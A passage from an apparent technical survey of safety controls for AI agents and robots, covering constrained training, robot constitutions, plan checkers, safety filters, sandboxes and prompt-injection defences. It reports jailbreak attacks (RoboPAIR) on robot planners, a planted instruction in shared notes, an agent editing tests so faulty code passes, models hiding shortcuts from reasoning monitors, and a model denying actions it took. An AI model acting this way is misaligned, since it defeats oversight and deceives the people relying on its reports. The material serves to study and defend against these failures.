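The other limit is that when the check misses an error, later checks that use the same data will miss it too. If the list of obstacles omits the deer, the planner will produce a sensible plan for an empty road. A plan checker that uses the same list will approve the plan, and a safety filter that keeps the car away from every listed obstacle will have nothing to correct. None of these components has malfunctioned, so none raises an alarm. A single faulty sensor misled the flight-control software of the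 Boeing 737 MAX in a similar way. Feng and colleagues warn that false satellite-positioning signals can also lead to unsafe navigation that checks on the plan's meaning do not detect. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or shared flaw disables several safeguards at once, and adding more checks that use the same data does not help.

A later safeguard therefore needs its own source of information. A laser scanner wired to a robot's stop circuit will stop the arm for a person the robot's cameras missed. Complete independence is harder to get when the system moves through the world. The monitor described by He and Schumann is separate software, but its signals come from the aircraft's own systems and include no ground truth. It can therefore catch a false position only if the error makes those signals inconsistent with each other or with the monitor's rules.

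## Decision: constraining the policy and checking its plans

A household robot moves its arm in much the same way whether it is carrying a knife to a cutting board or to a toddler. In both cases, the camera images are clear and the motors stay within their limits. The purpose of the movement differs, and the decision layer combines the task, the situation and the intended action. Similarly, a software agent might make two payments of the same size, one to a supplier and one to a fraudster who planted the request in an email. A payment gateway has the amount and the account number, but the agent's plan may also show where each request came from.

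The case for overseeing an agent at this layer is that it gives access to the meaning and intention behind the agent's actions. Developers can build constraints into the policy through training or written rules, or they can have a separate program examine the agent's plans or reasoning.

### Training with a limit on harm

Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program lets the policy try actions, scores the results with a reward, and adjusts the policy toward actions that scored well. The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but developers have to choose its size. The policy learns to cause harm to finish faster if the penalty is too small, and to do very little if it is too large.

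A constrained Markov decision process keeps reward and harm apart. At each step t, the agent takes an action and receives a reward r_t. It also incurs a cost c_i,t for each kind of harm i, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t]

while keeping

J_i(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c_i,t] ≤ b_i for every i.

E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce, γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and b_i is the limit for harm i.

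The usual way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method, which combines everything into one quantity:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − Σ λ_i (J_i(π) − b_i), with every λ_i ≥ 0.

Training alternates between adjusting the policy to raise L and the multipliers λ_i to lower it. Each multiplier is a penalty weight that rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. In *SafeDojo* (2026), for example, the limit is 0.2, and after each batch of trial runs the program adds 0.05 × (average cost − 0.2) to the multiplier. An average cost of 0.5 would raise the multiplier by 0.015.

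Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied the method to a vision-language-action model (VLA), an end-to-end policy for robots that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motion commands. They used a simulator with 150,000 indoor scenes, in which the robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. They defined five kinds of violation, each with a cost of 1:

- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
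- hitting an obstacle that the robot had seen earlier but that was no longer in view
- damaging fragile items near the target
- knocking down something precariously balanced, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

The policy first learned by imitating demonstrations and was then trained further under cost limits. The main comparison was with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to improve task success alone.

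| Task | Success with FLaRe | Success with SafeVLA | Average cost per run with FLaRe | Average cost per run with SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, the cost fell by about 84% and the success rate rose slightly. SafeVLA's cost also stayed low on tasks that almost always failed, averaging 2.2 per run compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, whose robot collided repeatedly. The SafeVLA robot tended to explore cautiously for a while and then mostly stop moving.

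A cost limit does little about hazards that are absent from training, so the training scenes mattered as much as the method. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with the same method in simple one-room scenes without the five hazards, the cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0. That was slightly worse than the 4.8 they got from a fixed penalty in the full set of scenes.

### What an average leaves open

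Suppose developers set the limit at an average of 0.01 violations per episode, where an episode is one run of a task. If a policy exactly meets this limit, a company with 1,000 robots running it, each completing 20 tasks a day, should expect about 200 violations a day. Because the limit applies only to the average, ten violations could be spread across ten episodes or all occur in one.

Such a limit fails the first condition in Schneider's theorem for a rule that a monitor can enforce, because it cannot be checked on each run separately. No single run can break it, so there is never a moment when a monitor should step in.

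SafeVLA's limits were much looser than 0.01. It set them at 20% of the cost that FLaRe reached. For finding an object, FLaRe's cost was about 11.6 per run, so the limit was about 2.3. The trained policy met this limit while still averaging almost two violations per run. Stricter limits reduced the cost, but the strictest one tested, 10%, could slightly lower the success rate.

A limit that holds in training may also fail elsewhere. When the researchers changed the colors in the scenes, the policy's cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 3.1, still far below FLaRe's cost in the original scenes. They also ran a policy trained this way on a real two-armed robot, where it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation. They report no violation rate for those runs.

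*SafeDojo* avoids real collisions during training by having the policy practice inside a video model, which predicts what the camera would show after each movement. One network scores progress on the task in the predicted images, and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle. In a simulated test with obstacles close to the target, the resulting policy completed the task without a collision in 53.25% of runs, compared with 45% for SafeVLA's method and 39% for imitation alone. With obstacles farther away, in a layout none of the policies had trained on, its lead over SafeVLA's method shrank to 0.12 percentage points (49.62% against 49.50%).

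SafeDojo's policy completed the task in 64.5% of the runs with nearby obstacles, but about one in six of those successes involved a collision. Yet the policy's cost was 0.101, well within the limit of 0.2. That cost was a prediction about imagined runs, and *SafeDojo* acknowledges that it does not establish that the original constraint holds in deployment.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective and has no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot runs. It proposes adding such a mechanism outside the policy, at the actuation layer. *ShieldVLA* (2026) keeps the constraint in training but changes what the policy learns. It trains a second network to estimate the safe set, the states from which the robot can still avoid failure at all future times. The policy learns to pursue the task inside that set and to recover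 near its edge. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA. The cost was still above zero, and the boundary of the safe set is a learned estimate.

### Rules in plain language

Training requires a numerical measure of every harm, but many household hazards are easier to describe in words than to count in a simulator. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind addressed such hazards with robot constitutions, which are lists of rules in ordinary language that developers place at the start of a model's input. Anyone can read a constitution, and an operator can adapt it to a particular hospital or kitchen without retraining the model.

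The researchers generated most of their rules automatically. They started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices and used a model that handles images and text to suggest a change that would make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator made the change. The first model then wrote instructions with good, neutral and bad consequences, along with rules to prevent the bad consequences. The same process produced part of the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. Other questions in the benchmark came from hospital injury reports.

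Whether an action is acceptable often depends on context. Picking up a chainsaw to cut off a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. In another example, the instruction was to leave the kitchen unattended with the stove on. The model classified this as a violation, cited a rule about fire or electrical hazards, and suggested turning the stove off first.

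With the best constitution, the model's answers matched people's judgments 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or none at all. Automatically revising the rules raised one generated constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. Some of the mismatches that remained with the best constitution may reflect taste, since people disagree about what is desirable.

These figures measure how well a model judges a described or pictured instruction. They don't show whether a robot obeys its constitution, because the rules are only text that the model takes into account. Sermanet and colleagues note that very short constitutions, such as a general principle to do what is best for humanity, rely more on the underlying model being well-intended. Long, prescriptive ones were more robust when the model was adversarial or compromised. The researchers looked for a middle ground because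 broader rules cover situations that nobody listed.

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's most capable VLA the same day. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, Google reported 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon is a general-purpose model, so the figure does not show how well the VLA resists jailbreaks. If one attempt in 200 succeeds and attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success in about 140 tries.

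### Good rules and a wrong picture

A model can apply a rule correctly in a written question and still break it when controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always responded safely and honestly to text descriptions of the scenarios, but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot in them. Haiku 5.5, for instance, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the results are not estimates of how often such failures would happen in a home.

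The experiment illustrates the main weakness of constraints inside the policy, which is that the same error that causes a harmful action also disables the safeguard. If a model does not recognize that the person asking is a toddler, neither a rule about children and knives nor training to follow it has any effect. Kim and colleagues add that safety inside the model puts no barrier between decision and movement that the model cannot bypass.

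Refusals by the model are just as uneven. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a test in which the organization Robocurve gave three AI policies control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly asked them to carry out five hazardous tasks. The policies explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. Not all of the other 278 trials ended in a completed harmful act, since a robot may also fail because it is clumsy, but this protection disappears as robots improve.

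An overseer cannot rely on asking the agent afterward what it did. In 62 of 100 runs in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had.

### A checker that never sees the request

A separate program can check the plan instead. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues built one called RoboGuard (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025). It checks plans that a language model writes for a robot as a series of commands, such as goto(region_1), before the robot carries them out.

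In RoboGuard's first stage, a second language model turns general rules into specific ones. It receives the designer's rules (respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, avoid hazardous areas), a list of the robot's commands, and the robot's current map of places and objects. It works through the rules one at a time and writes the results in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, never or eventually. If the map shows a person in region 2, for example, "do not harm anyone" might become "never goto(region_2)". RoboGuard then joins the specific rules into one requirement:

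φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ,

where ∧ means "and". This model never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak in that request cannot reach it directly.

The second stage is conventional software. It converts the requirement into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and runs the plan through it command by command. If the automaton ends in an acceptable state, the robot carries out the plan. If not, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that meets the requirement. The researchers proved that the output always satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposed.

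As with the hot pan, a judgment about meaning becomes a rule that simple software can enforce. The proof covers only the enforcement, so if the language model in the first stage leaves out a rule, the second stage correctly enforces an incomplete list.

The researchers tested seven harmful tasks, including blocking an emergency exit, knocking a shelf onto a bystander and finding the most harmful place to detonate a bomb. They phrased each task in ten ways and ran each phrasing in three types of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack. The strongest attacks used RoboPAIR, a program that searches for prompts that jailbreak a robot's planner.

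| Attack | Unsafe plans executed without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans executed with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, aimed at the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, aimed at the guarded robot | n/a | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to RoboGuard's internal state and the map | n/a | 5.2% |

The planner's own training led it to reject nearly all harmful requests made without a jailbreak, but gave little protection against jailbreaks. RoboGuard stopped most of those attacks without blocking any safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the RoboPAIR jailbreak succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the better result on the real robot to easier conditions, because they could create harder situations in simulation.

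The failures came from the first stage. In some cases, the checker had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Step-by-step reasoning made such mistakes less common. In tests set in an office building, RoboPAIR succeeded 4.3% of the time against the normal checker and 12.8% when the checker had to write its rules without reasoning first.

The planner and the checker both used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Sharing a model mattered little in these tests, because the attacks worked through the user's prompt, which the checker never saw. It could matter more for ordinary mistakes, because if GPT-4o overlooks a danger when it writes a plan, it may overlook the same danger when it writes the rules. The experiments concentrated on attacks, so they do not show how often this happens. Using a different model for the checker might help, but two models trained on similar text may overlook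 some of the same dangers.

The planner and checker also share a map. In one demonstration, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard added a rule that kept the robot away. If the mapping software had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have added the rule. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly wrong map would cause safety failures and that preventing them requires safeguards at the perception layer.

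Even with a correct map, the checker approves only commands, not the movements that carry them out. Temporal logic over a command such as goto doesn't specify speeds or forces, so the robot could still hit someone on the way to an approved destination. Each check takes one query to a language model and about 4,300 tokens (word fragments), which the researchers consider little enough to run while the robot is working. But the check runs once per plan, and a motor controller may issue hundreds of commands while the robot carries out that plan.

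### Reading the agent's reasoning

A plan lists the steps an agent intends to take, but not always the purpose behind them. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal the purpose. For example, a software agent asked to repair a program might write that it will change the test so that the faulty program passes. The edit alone might look like routine maintenance, but a person or a second model reading the reasoning could stop the agent before it changes the file.

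This kind of monitoring works only if the written reasoning reflects what leads to the action, and training could weaken that connection. If developers penalize the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as changing the test, it could learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms even if the model took as many shortcuts as before.

Developers can penalize shortcuts they find in the agent's actions, and use its reasoning only to decide when to stop a run or investigate. Even then, reasoning with no sign of a shortcut would not show that the agent took none.

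The same problem could arise in a constrained Markov decision process if developers used the monitor's alarms as the cost. The policy could then stay within the cost limit by writing less about its shortcuts, without reducing the harm.

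## Actuation: limiting and correcting what is carried out

A control at the actuation layer acts on the command about to take effect, so it does not depend on the agent's explanation of its reasons. A safety filter lets a machine work much faster than a fixed limit does, but it needs a model of how the machine moves and accurate information about its surroundings.

### Fixed limits

A clamp replaces any command outside a set range with the nearest value inside it. If the range runs from −1 to 1 and the policy sends the command u, the motor receives

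max(−1, min(1, u)).

Engineers use clamps to keep commands within what a motor can physically do (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). A clamp with a tighter range can also serve as a safeguard. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts such a clamp around a VLA, in software separate from the model, so an operator can replace the VLA and keep the clamp.

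For robots that may touch people, ISO/TS 15066 sets a maximum force for each region of the body. A robot that pins a person against something may press with up to 65 newtons on the face, 140 on the chest or hand, and 220 on the thigh. A brief blow to the chest, hand or thigh may be twice as strong if the person is free to recoil. A controller can't clamp the force of a blow directly, because the force depends on how heavy and how soft the colliding bodies are. The specification therefore treats the body region as a spring and converts the force into a speed:

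v_max = F_max / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.

Here k is the stiffness of the body region and m_H its effective mass. The robot's effective mass, m_R, is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has an m_R of 12 kilograms. The specification's values for the chest are 40 kilograms and 25,000 newtons per meter, so a limit of 280 newtons allows this arm a speed of about 0.58 meters per second. For a hand (0.6 kilograms and 75,000 newtons per meter), the same force limit allows about 1.35 meters per second, largely because a hand is light and moves easily when struck.

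Somebody has to decide in advance which parts of a person's body the arm can reach. Enforcing the cap then requires only a measurement of the arm's own speed, with no information about the surroundings, and an inspector can test it with a force gauge. But the cap is the same for all contacts, and a knife cuts at far less than 140 newtons, so the specification also limits pressure. Software can have similar caps. A maximum number of orders per minute might have limited the runaway orders that the trading firm Knight Capital sent in 2012.

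### The safe set

A more selective control needs a definition of what it should prevent. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) starts from a failure set, which contains every state the system must never enter, such as a robot touching an obstacle. A system can be outside this set but unable to avoid entering it, so checking its current state is not enough. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall is moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash.

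A safe set excludes such states as well. It contains no failures, and from every state in it, some available action keeps the system inside it. Take a robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 meters per second squared. At speed v, it needs

0.1v + v²/4

meters to stop. At 2 meters per second, that is 0.2 meters while it reacts and 1.0 meter while it brakes, or 1.2 meters in total. If a stationary obstacle lies d meters ahead, the robot is in a safe set as long as d is at least this stopping distance.

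A system can have many safe sets. One consists of all the positions in which the robot stands still without touching anything, but a robot confined to it would be useless. The maximal safe set, Ω*, contains every state from which the system can still avoid failure forever. The least restrictive filter lets an action u through in state x whenever

f(x, u, d) ∈ Ω* for every disturbance d in D,

and otherwise substitutes an action that meets this condition. The function f predicts the next state. The disturbance d (a separate quantity from the distance above) stands for influences such as wind or a worn motor, and D is the range of disturbances that the designers allow for. The filter needs no information about the task, so engineers can design it once and then change the policy freely. Its guarantee lapses if a disturbance falls outside D.

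Computing Ω* exactly means solving a game between the controller and a disturbance chosen to force a failure. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. An arm with six joints has twelve, a position and a speed for each joint. Most filters therefore use a smaller safe set, which is easier to compute but makes them intervene more often than necessary.

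### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers can get a usable safe set by starting from a controller they already trust. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one that uses the control laws of the older 747. The system switches to the simple controller before it reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

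Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, write this kind of switching as a rule:

- carry out the policy's action a if Δ(s, a) > Δ_min
- otherwise carry out the safe controller's action.

Δ(s, a) is the safety margin of taking action a in state s. The monitor can calculate this margin by comparing the state with a safe region that engineers computed in advance, or by simulating what would happen if the safe controller took over after the next action. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) calls these methods explicit and implicit monitoring, and tests both on a spacecraft with a speed limit.

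With the simulation method, the monitor checks in every control cycle whether the safe controller could still bring the system to a known safe condition, such as a standstill, after the proposed action and without a failure on the way. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the safe controller takes over at once, which it can do because it passed the same test one cycle earlier. Hsu and colleagues show that this reasoning applies to every filter they review, so a filter always keeps its fallback available, even if it never uses it.

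The unverified controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot of an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, an automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed only the aircraft's path, the terrain and one maneuver that works, so it could act without diagnosing the pilot's condition.

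As in He and Schumann's aircraft, control can jump back and forth if the policy keeps pushing toward the boundary of the safe region. Cao, Zhao and colleagues propose blending the two commands instead:

executed action = (1 − λ) × policy's action + λ × safe action,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. They tried this in simulations and on a real cart that balances a pole. The smooth part of the method limits the probability of an unsafe action rather than ruling it out, so the design can also keep a hard switch for the last moment. Blending is also a poor fit for some choices. If the policy would pass an obstacle on the left and the safe controller would pass it on the right, the average of the two steers straight at it.

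### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows a gradual correction without a second controller to blend in. It is a function h of the state that is zero at the edge of the safe set, positive inside and negative outside. The filter chooses the action u closest to the intended one:

minimize ‖u − u_intended‖²
subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. Deep inside the safe set, the condition lets the system move quickly toward the edge. The allowed speed of approach falls as the system gets closer, and at the edge h must not decrease at all. For many machines, enforcing this condition is a small optimization problem that a computer can solve in every control cycle.

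For the braking robot, a suitable function is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance:

h = d − 0.1v − v²/4.

With the simple choice α(h) = h, working out dh/dt gives an upper limit on the robot's acceleration:

u ≤ (h − v) / (0.1 + v/2).

| Distance to the obstacle at 2 m/s | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 m | 3.0 | +0.9 m/s² |
| 3.2 m | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2.2 m | 1.0 | −0.9 m/s² |
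| 1.2 m | 0 | −1.8 m/s² |

At 4.2 meters, the robot may still speed up a little. From 3.2 meters on, it has to slow down, gently at first. The least restrictive filter would do nothing until 1.2 meters and then apply full braking. Engineers choose how early and how gradually the robot slows down by setting α. With α(h) = 5h, for example, the robot could hold its speed until 1.6 meters.

The calculation is easy once h exists, but nobody has a general method for finding h for a complicated machine. Hsu and colleagues report that the available methods work for restricted classes of systems and scale badly, especially when several agents move around each other. Researchers have also trained neural networks to serve as h, which helps with complicated machines, but the resulting filter has no guarantee unless somebody verifies the network separately. The AEGIS filter in *VLSA* applies a control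 barrier function to the commands of a VLA.

### An obstacle 0.4 meters too far away

The value of h is only as accurate as the measured distance. Suppose the same robot is moving at 2 meters per second and perception places the obstacle 0.4 meters farther away than it is. The least restrictive filter starts to brake when the measured distance is 1.2 meters, but the true distance is 0.8. The robot covers 0.2 meters before the brakes act, which leaves 0.6 meters of braking. It reaches the obstacle at

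√(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.6) = √1.6 ≈ 1.3 meters per second.

The filter worked exactly as designed, and its proof contains no error. The proof just assumed a correct distance.

For this robot, an error of e meters leads to an impact at 2√e meters per second, up to the full 2 meters per second for errors of a meter or more. Even a small error of just over 6 centimeters leads to an impact at 0.5 meters per second.

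A fixed cap of 0.5 meters per second would have kept the impact at or below that speed even if perception had missed the obstacle completely. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the collision at 1.3 meters per second carries about 6.8 times as much energy as one at the cap. However, the capped robot takes 40 seconds instead of 10 to travel down a 20-meter aisle, and it is slowed this way on every trip, even when perception makes no mistake.

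Designers can reduce the conflict by adding a margin. If they know that the distance reading is never off by more than 0.4 meters, the filter can start braking at a measured 1.6 meters and the robot will stop in time. But someone has to establish that bound, which is hard when perception relies on a camera and a neural network. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a provably safe system also needs a verified perception module, whose observations are correct within known noise bounds.

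Areas the robot has not observed are easier to handle. Hsu and colleagues describe a filter that treats all unobserved space as if it might contain an obstacle. It allows an action only if the robot could still stop within the space its sensors have found to be free. The robot therefore slows down before a blind corner and speeds up when the view opens. The filter does not protect against obstacles in space that the sensors wrongly report as free.

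A fixed cap and a filter also work well together, because the filter can prevent most collisions and the cap limits the damage from those the filter misses. Separation monitoring is a compromise between the two, since it lowers the speed limit as a person approaches.

### Masking, replacing and projecting

Designers of a filter that can tell safe actions from unsafe ones still have to choose how it intervenes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) compares two positions for such a filter, called a shield. A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, giving it a list of safe actions to pick from, while a post-posed shield acts after the choice and changes it only if it is unsafe.

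Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and up to 1 liter per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The agent has to learn how to save energy while the shield keeps every move within these rules.

If the agent opens the valve when the tank holds 95 liters, 6 more liters might flow in before the valve may close again, and the tank could overflow. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 liters, even though nothing has gone wrong at that point. To find such limits, a program treats the problem as a game in which the water flows in the worst way the rules allow, and it works through all 602 states in advance. The resulting shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation that nothing could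 later prevent. The guarantee would no longer hold if a faulty pipe let in 3 liters per second, which is more than the rules allow.

A post-posed shield can work with a finished agent, even one that has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranked list of actions to preserve more of its intention. The shield then carries out the first safe one.

Krasowski and colleagues divide the field into three methods:

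- **Masking** removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. If the policy chooses among a few discrete actions, the mask sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* does something similar to a language model's commands.
- **Replacement** discards an unsafe action and carries out a different one, which may come from a backup controller or be a random choice among the safe actions.
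- **Projection** carries out the safe action closest to the one the agent chose, as a control barrier function does.

They compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a small drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and trained each combination ten times. All three methods prevented every violation. Without a filter, three of the five algorithms produced drone controllers with violation rates of 94% to 96%.

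The table shows how the trained drone controllers performed. Scores closer to zero are better, and replacement here means a random safe action.

| Learning algorithm | Score with replacement | Score with projection | Actions changed by replacement | Actions changed by projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | 23% | 47% |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | 2% | 46% |
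| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | 12% | 26% |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0% | 12% |
| SAC | −0.15 | −0.20 | 5% | 52% |

Replacement scored better than projection with four of the five algorithms, and the filter intervened less often with all five. This is surprising because replacement picks a random safe action regardless of what the agent was trying to do, whereas projection picks the safe action closest to the agent's choice. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that projection does worse because the closest safe action usually lies right at the edge of what is safe, which leaves the drone fewer safe actions at the next step. A few unsafe choices in a row can leave it with almost none. Small numerical errors can then make the projection problem unsolvable, so the system needs a backup controller anyway.

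Masking scored −0.16 with TD3, better than either alternative, but −0.43 with the continuous version of PPO, worse than both. Masking requires identifying a large part of the safe actions before the agent chooses, while replacement requires finding only one. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues had to approximate the safe actions with a box centered in the full range, which excludes many safe actions.

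They recommend replacement as the simplest method and advise against projection unless a team already has a suitable barrier function. Two small stabilization tasks are thin evidence for such a general preference. The drone has only six state variables and a known model, advantages that a robot in a kitchen lacks. Still, a filter that lets the robot drift to the edge of the safe set is a poor choice wherever the model is uncertain, and that part of the argument does not depend on the benchmark.

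The choice also affects agents that are still learning. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained with a shield outperformed agents given one only after training, whose habits could conflict with it. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, note that projection turns many unsafe actions into the same safe one, so a learning agent gets the same result for a small mistake as for a large one.

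### Tool permissions and sandboxes

A language model produces only text. When it names a tool and the values to use, the surrounding program runs the call and returns the result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same arrangement for robots in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, with one tool call per turn. The surrounding program is a natural place for a check, because a call has no effect until the program runs it.

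The usual check on an agent's tool calls is a fixed permission list, often with a person's approval required for some calls. The list treats all uses of a tool alike, although the same tool may delete a temporary file or a configuration file the whole company depends on. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) objects that fixed permissions can't adapt to such differences, and that approval requests need a person's constant attention, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent.

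A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can affect, not which tools it can choose. The agent's programs run in a closed-off part of a computer, where the operating system lets them access only certain folders and network addresses. This limit applies to every program the agent starts, including scripts it has just written, so it also covers actions that a list of forbidden commands would miss. However, the agent can still do damage within the sandbox. If one of those folders contains the only copy of a customer database, the sandbox does not protect it.

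Fokou's design adds a check on individual calls. The language model runs in a process that cannot carry out any action. A separate process, which the model cannot modify, first checks each proposed call against fixed rules. If the rules are inconclusive, it uses a classifier, and then a second language model. It also tracks whether sensitive data has entered the agent's work, and it saves the current state before a destructive step so that an operator can restore it. Restoring a saved state cannot undo a robot's physical actions or recall a sent email.

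To test the design, Fokou assumed that the agent was already fully compromised and sent 280 harmful calls directly to the checking process. The default settings blocked 98.9% of them, so about three got through, and the strictest settings blocked all 280. Bypassing the model makes sense here because the safeguard should work regardless of the model. But Fokou designed both the system and the attacks, and the harmless calls in such a test may be easier to recognize than those in a real office. The reported lack of false alarms is therefore hard to generalize.

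None of these designs computes a safe set. A robot's filter can predict where the arm will be in a tenth of a second because engineers have equations for its motion, but no such equations exist for how a company's computers, customers and suppliers will respond to an email. Software safeguards therefore mostly check whether a call breaks a rule now and seldom predict whether it will make a later failure unavoidable.

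### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of information came from. CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, a conventional program that carries out instructions step by step.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send the minutes of a meeting to a new colleague whose address is in some shared notes. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the address and sends the minutes. The interpreter runs the program and, to extract the address, gives the notes to the second model, which has no tools and can only return a value. An instruction planted in the notes therefore cannot add a step to the program, because the first model never receives the notes.

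The planted text could still lead the second model to return a wrong address. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a security policy before each tool call. A policy might allow the minutes to go only to people who already have access, and require the user's confirmation for anyone else.

The labels also partly get around Schneider's result that a monitor watching a single run can't enforce rules about leaking information. The interpreter instead enforces a stricter rule, that nothing derived from a confidential file may go to an outsider. A violation of that rule happens at a definite moment in a single run, so a monitor can enforce it. However, the rule also blocks messages that would have revealed nothing important.

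On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is about one-twelfth fewer tasks, a modest loss for a guarantee that does not depend on either model recognizing an attack. But the guarantee applies only to what the policies cover, and somebody has to write those policies for every tool.

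The design doesn't suit some tasks. If a user asks the agent to do whatever the landlord's latest email requests, the first model cannot write the program in advance, because the steps are in the email. And if the shared notes give the wrong date for the next meeting, CaMeL will correctly label the date's source but still pass on the wrong date.

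## Power: cutting energy, computing or access

A safety filter has to tell harmful commands from harmless ones, and even a fixed cap has to be set at the right level. Cutting an agent off avoids both problems, but someone still has to decide when to do it and then deal with whatever the agent leaves behind.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop.

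| Stop category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once, and the machine runs down by itself | A conveyor belt coasts to a halt |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine and lose power once it has stopped | A drive brakes a heavy saw blade, then switches off |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine and keep their power | A robot arm holds its position while a worker loads a part |

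An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, since a fault could restart a motor that still has power. Category 0 depends on the fewest parts because no controller has to act. It can be slower, though, because a heavy saw blade might coast for a minute when its motor could have braked it in a few seconds. Category 1 allows that braking but relies on the controller, which may be the part that failed. Designers therefore often add a timer that cuts the power after, say, five seconds, whether or not the blade has stopped.

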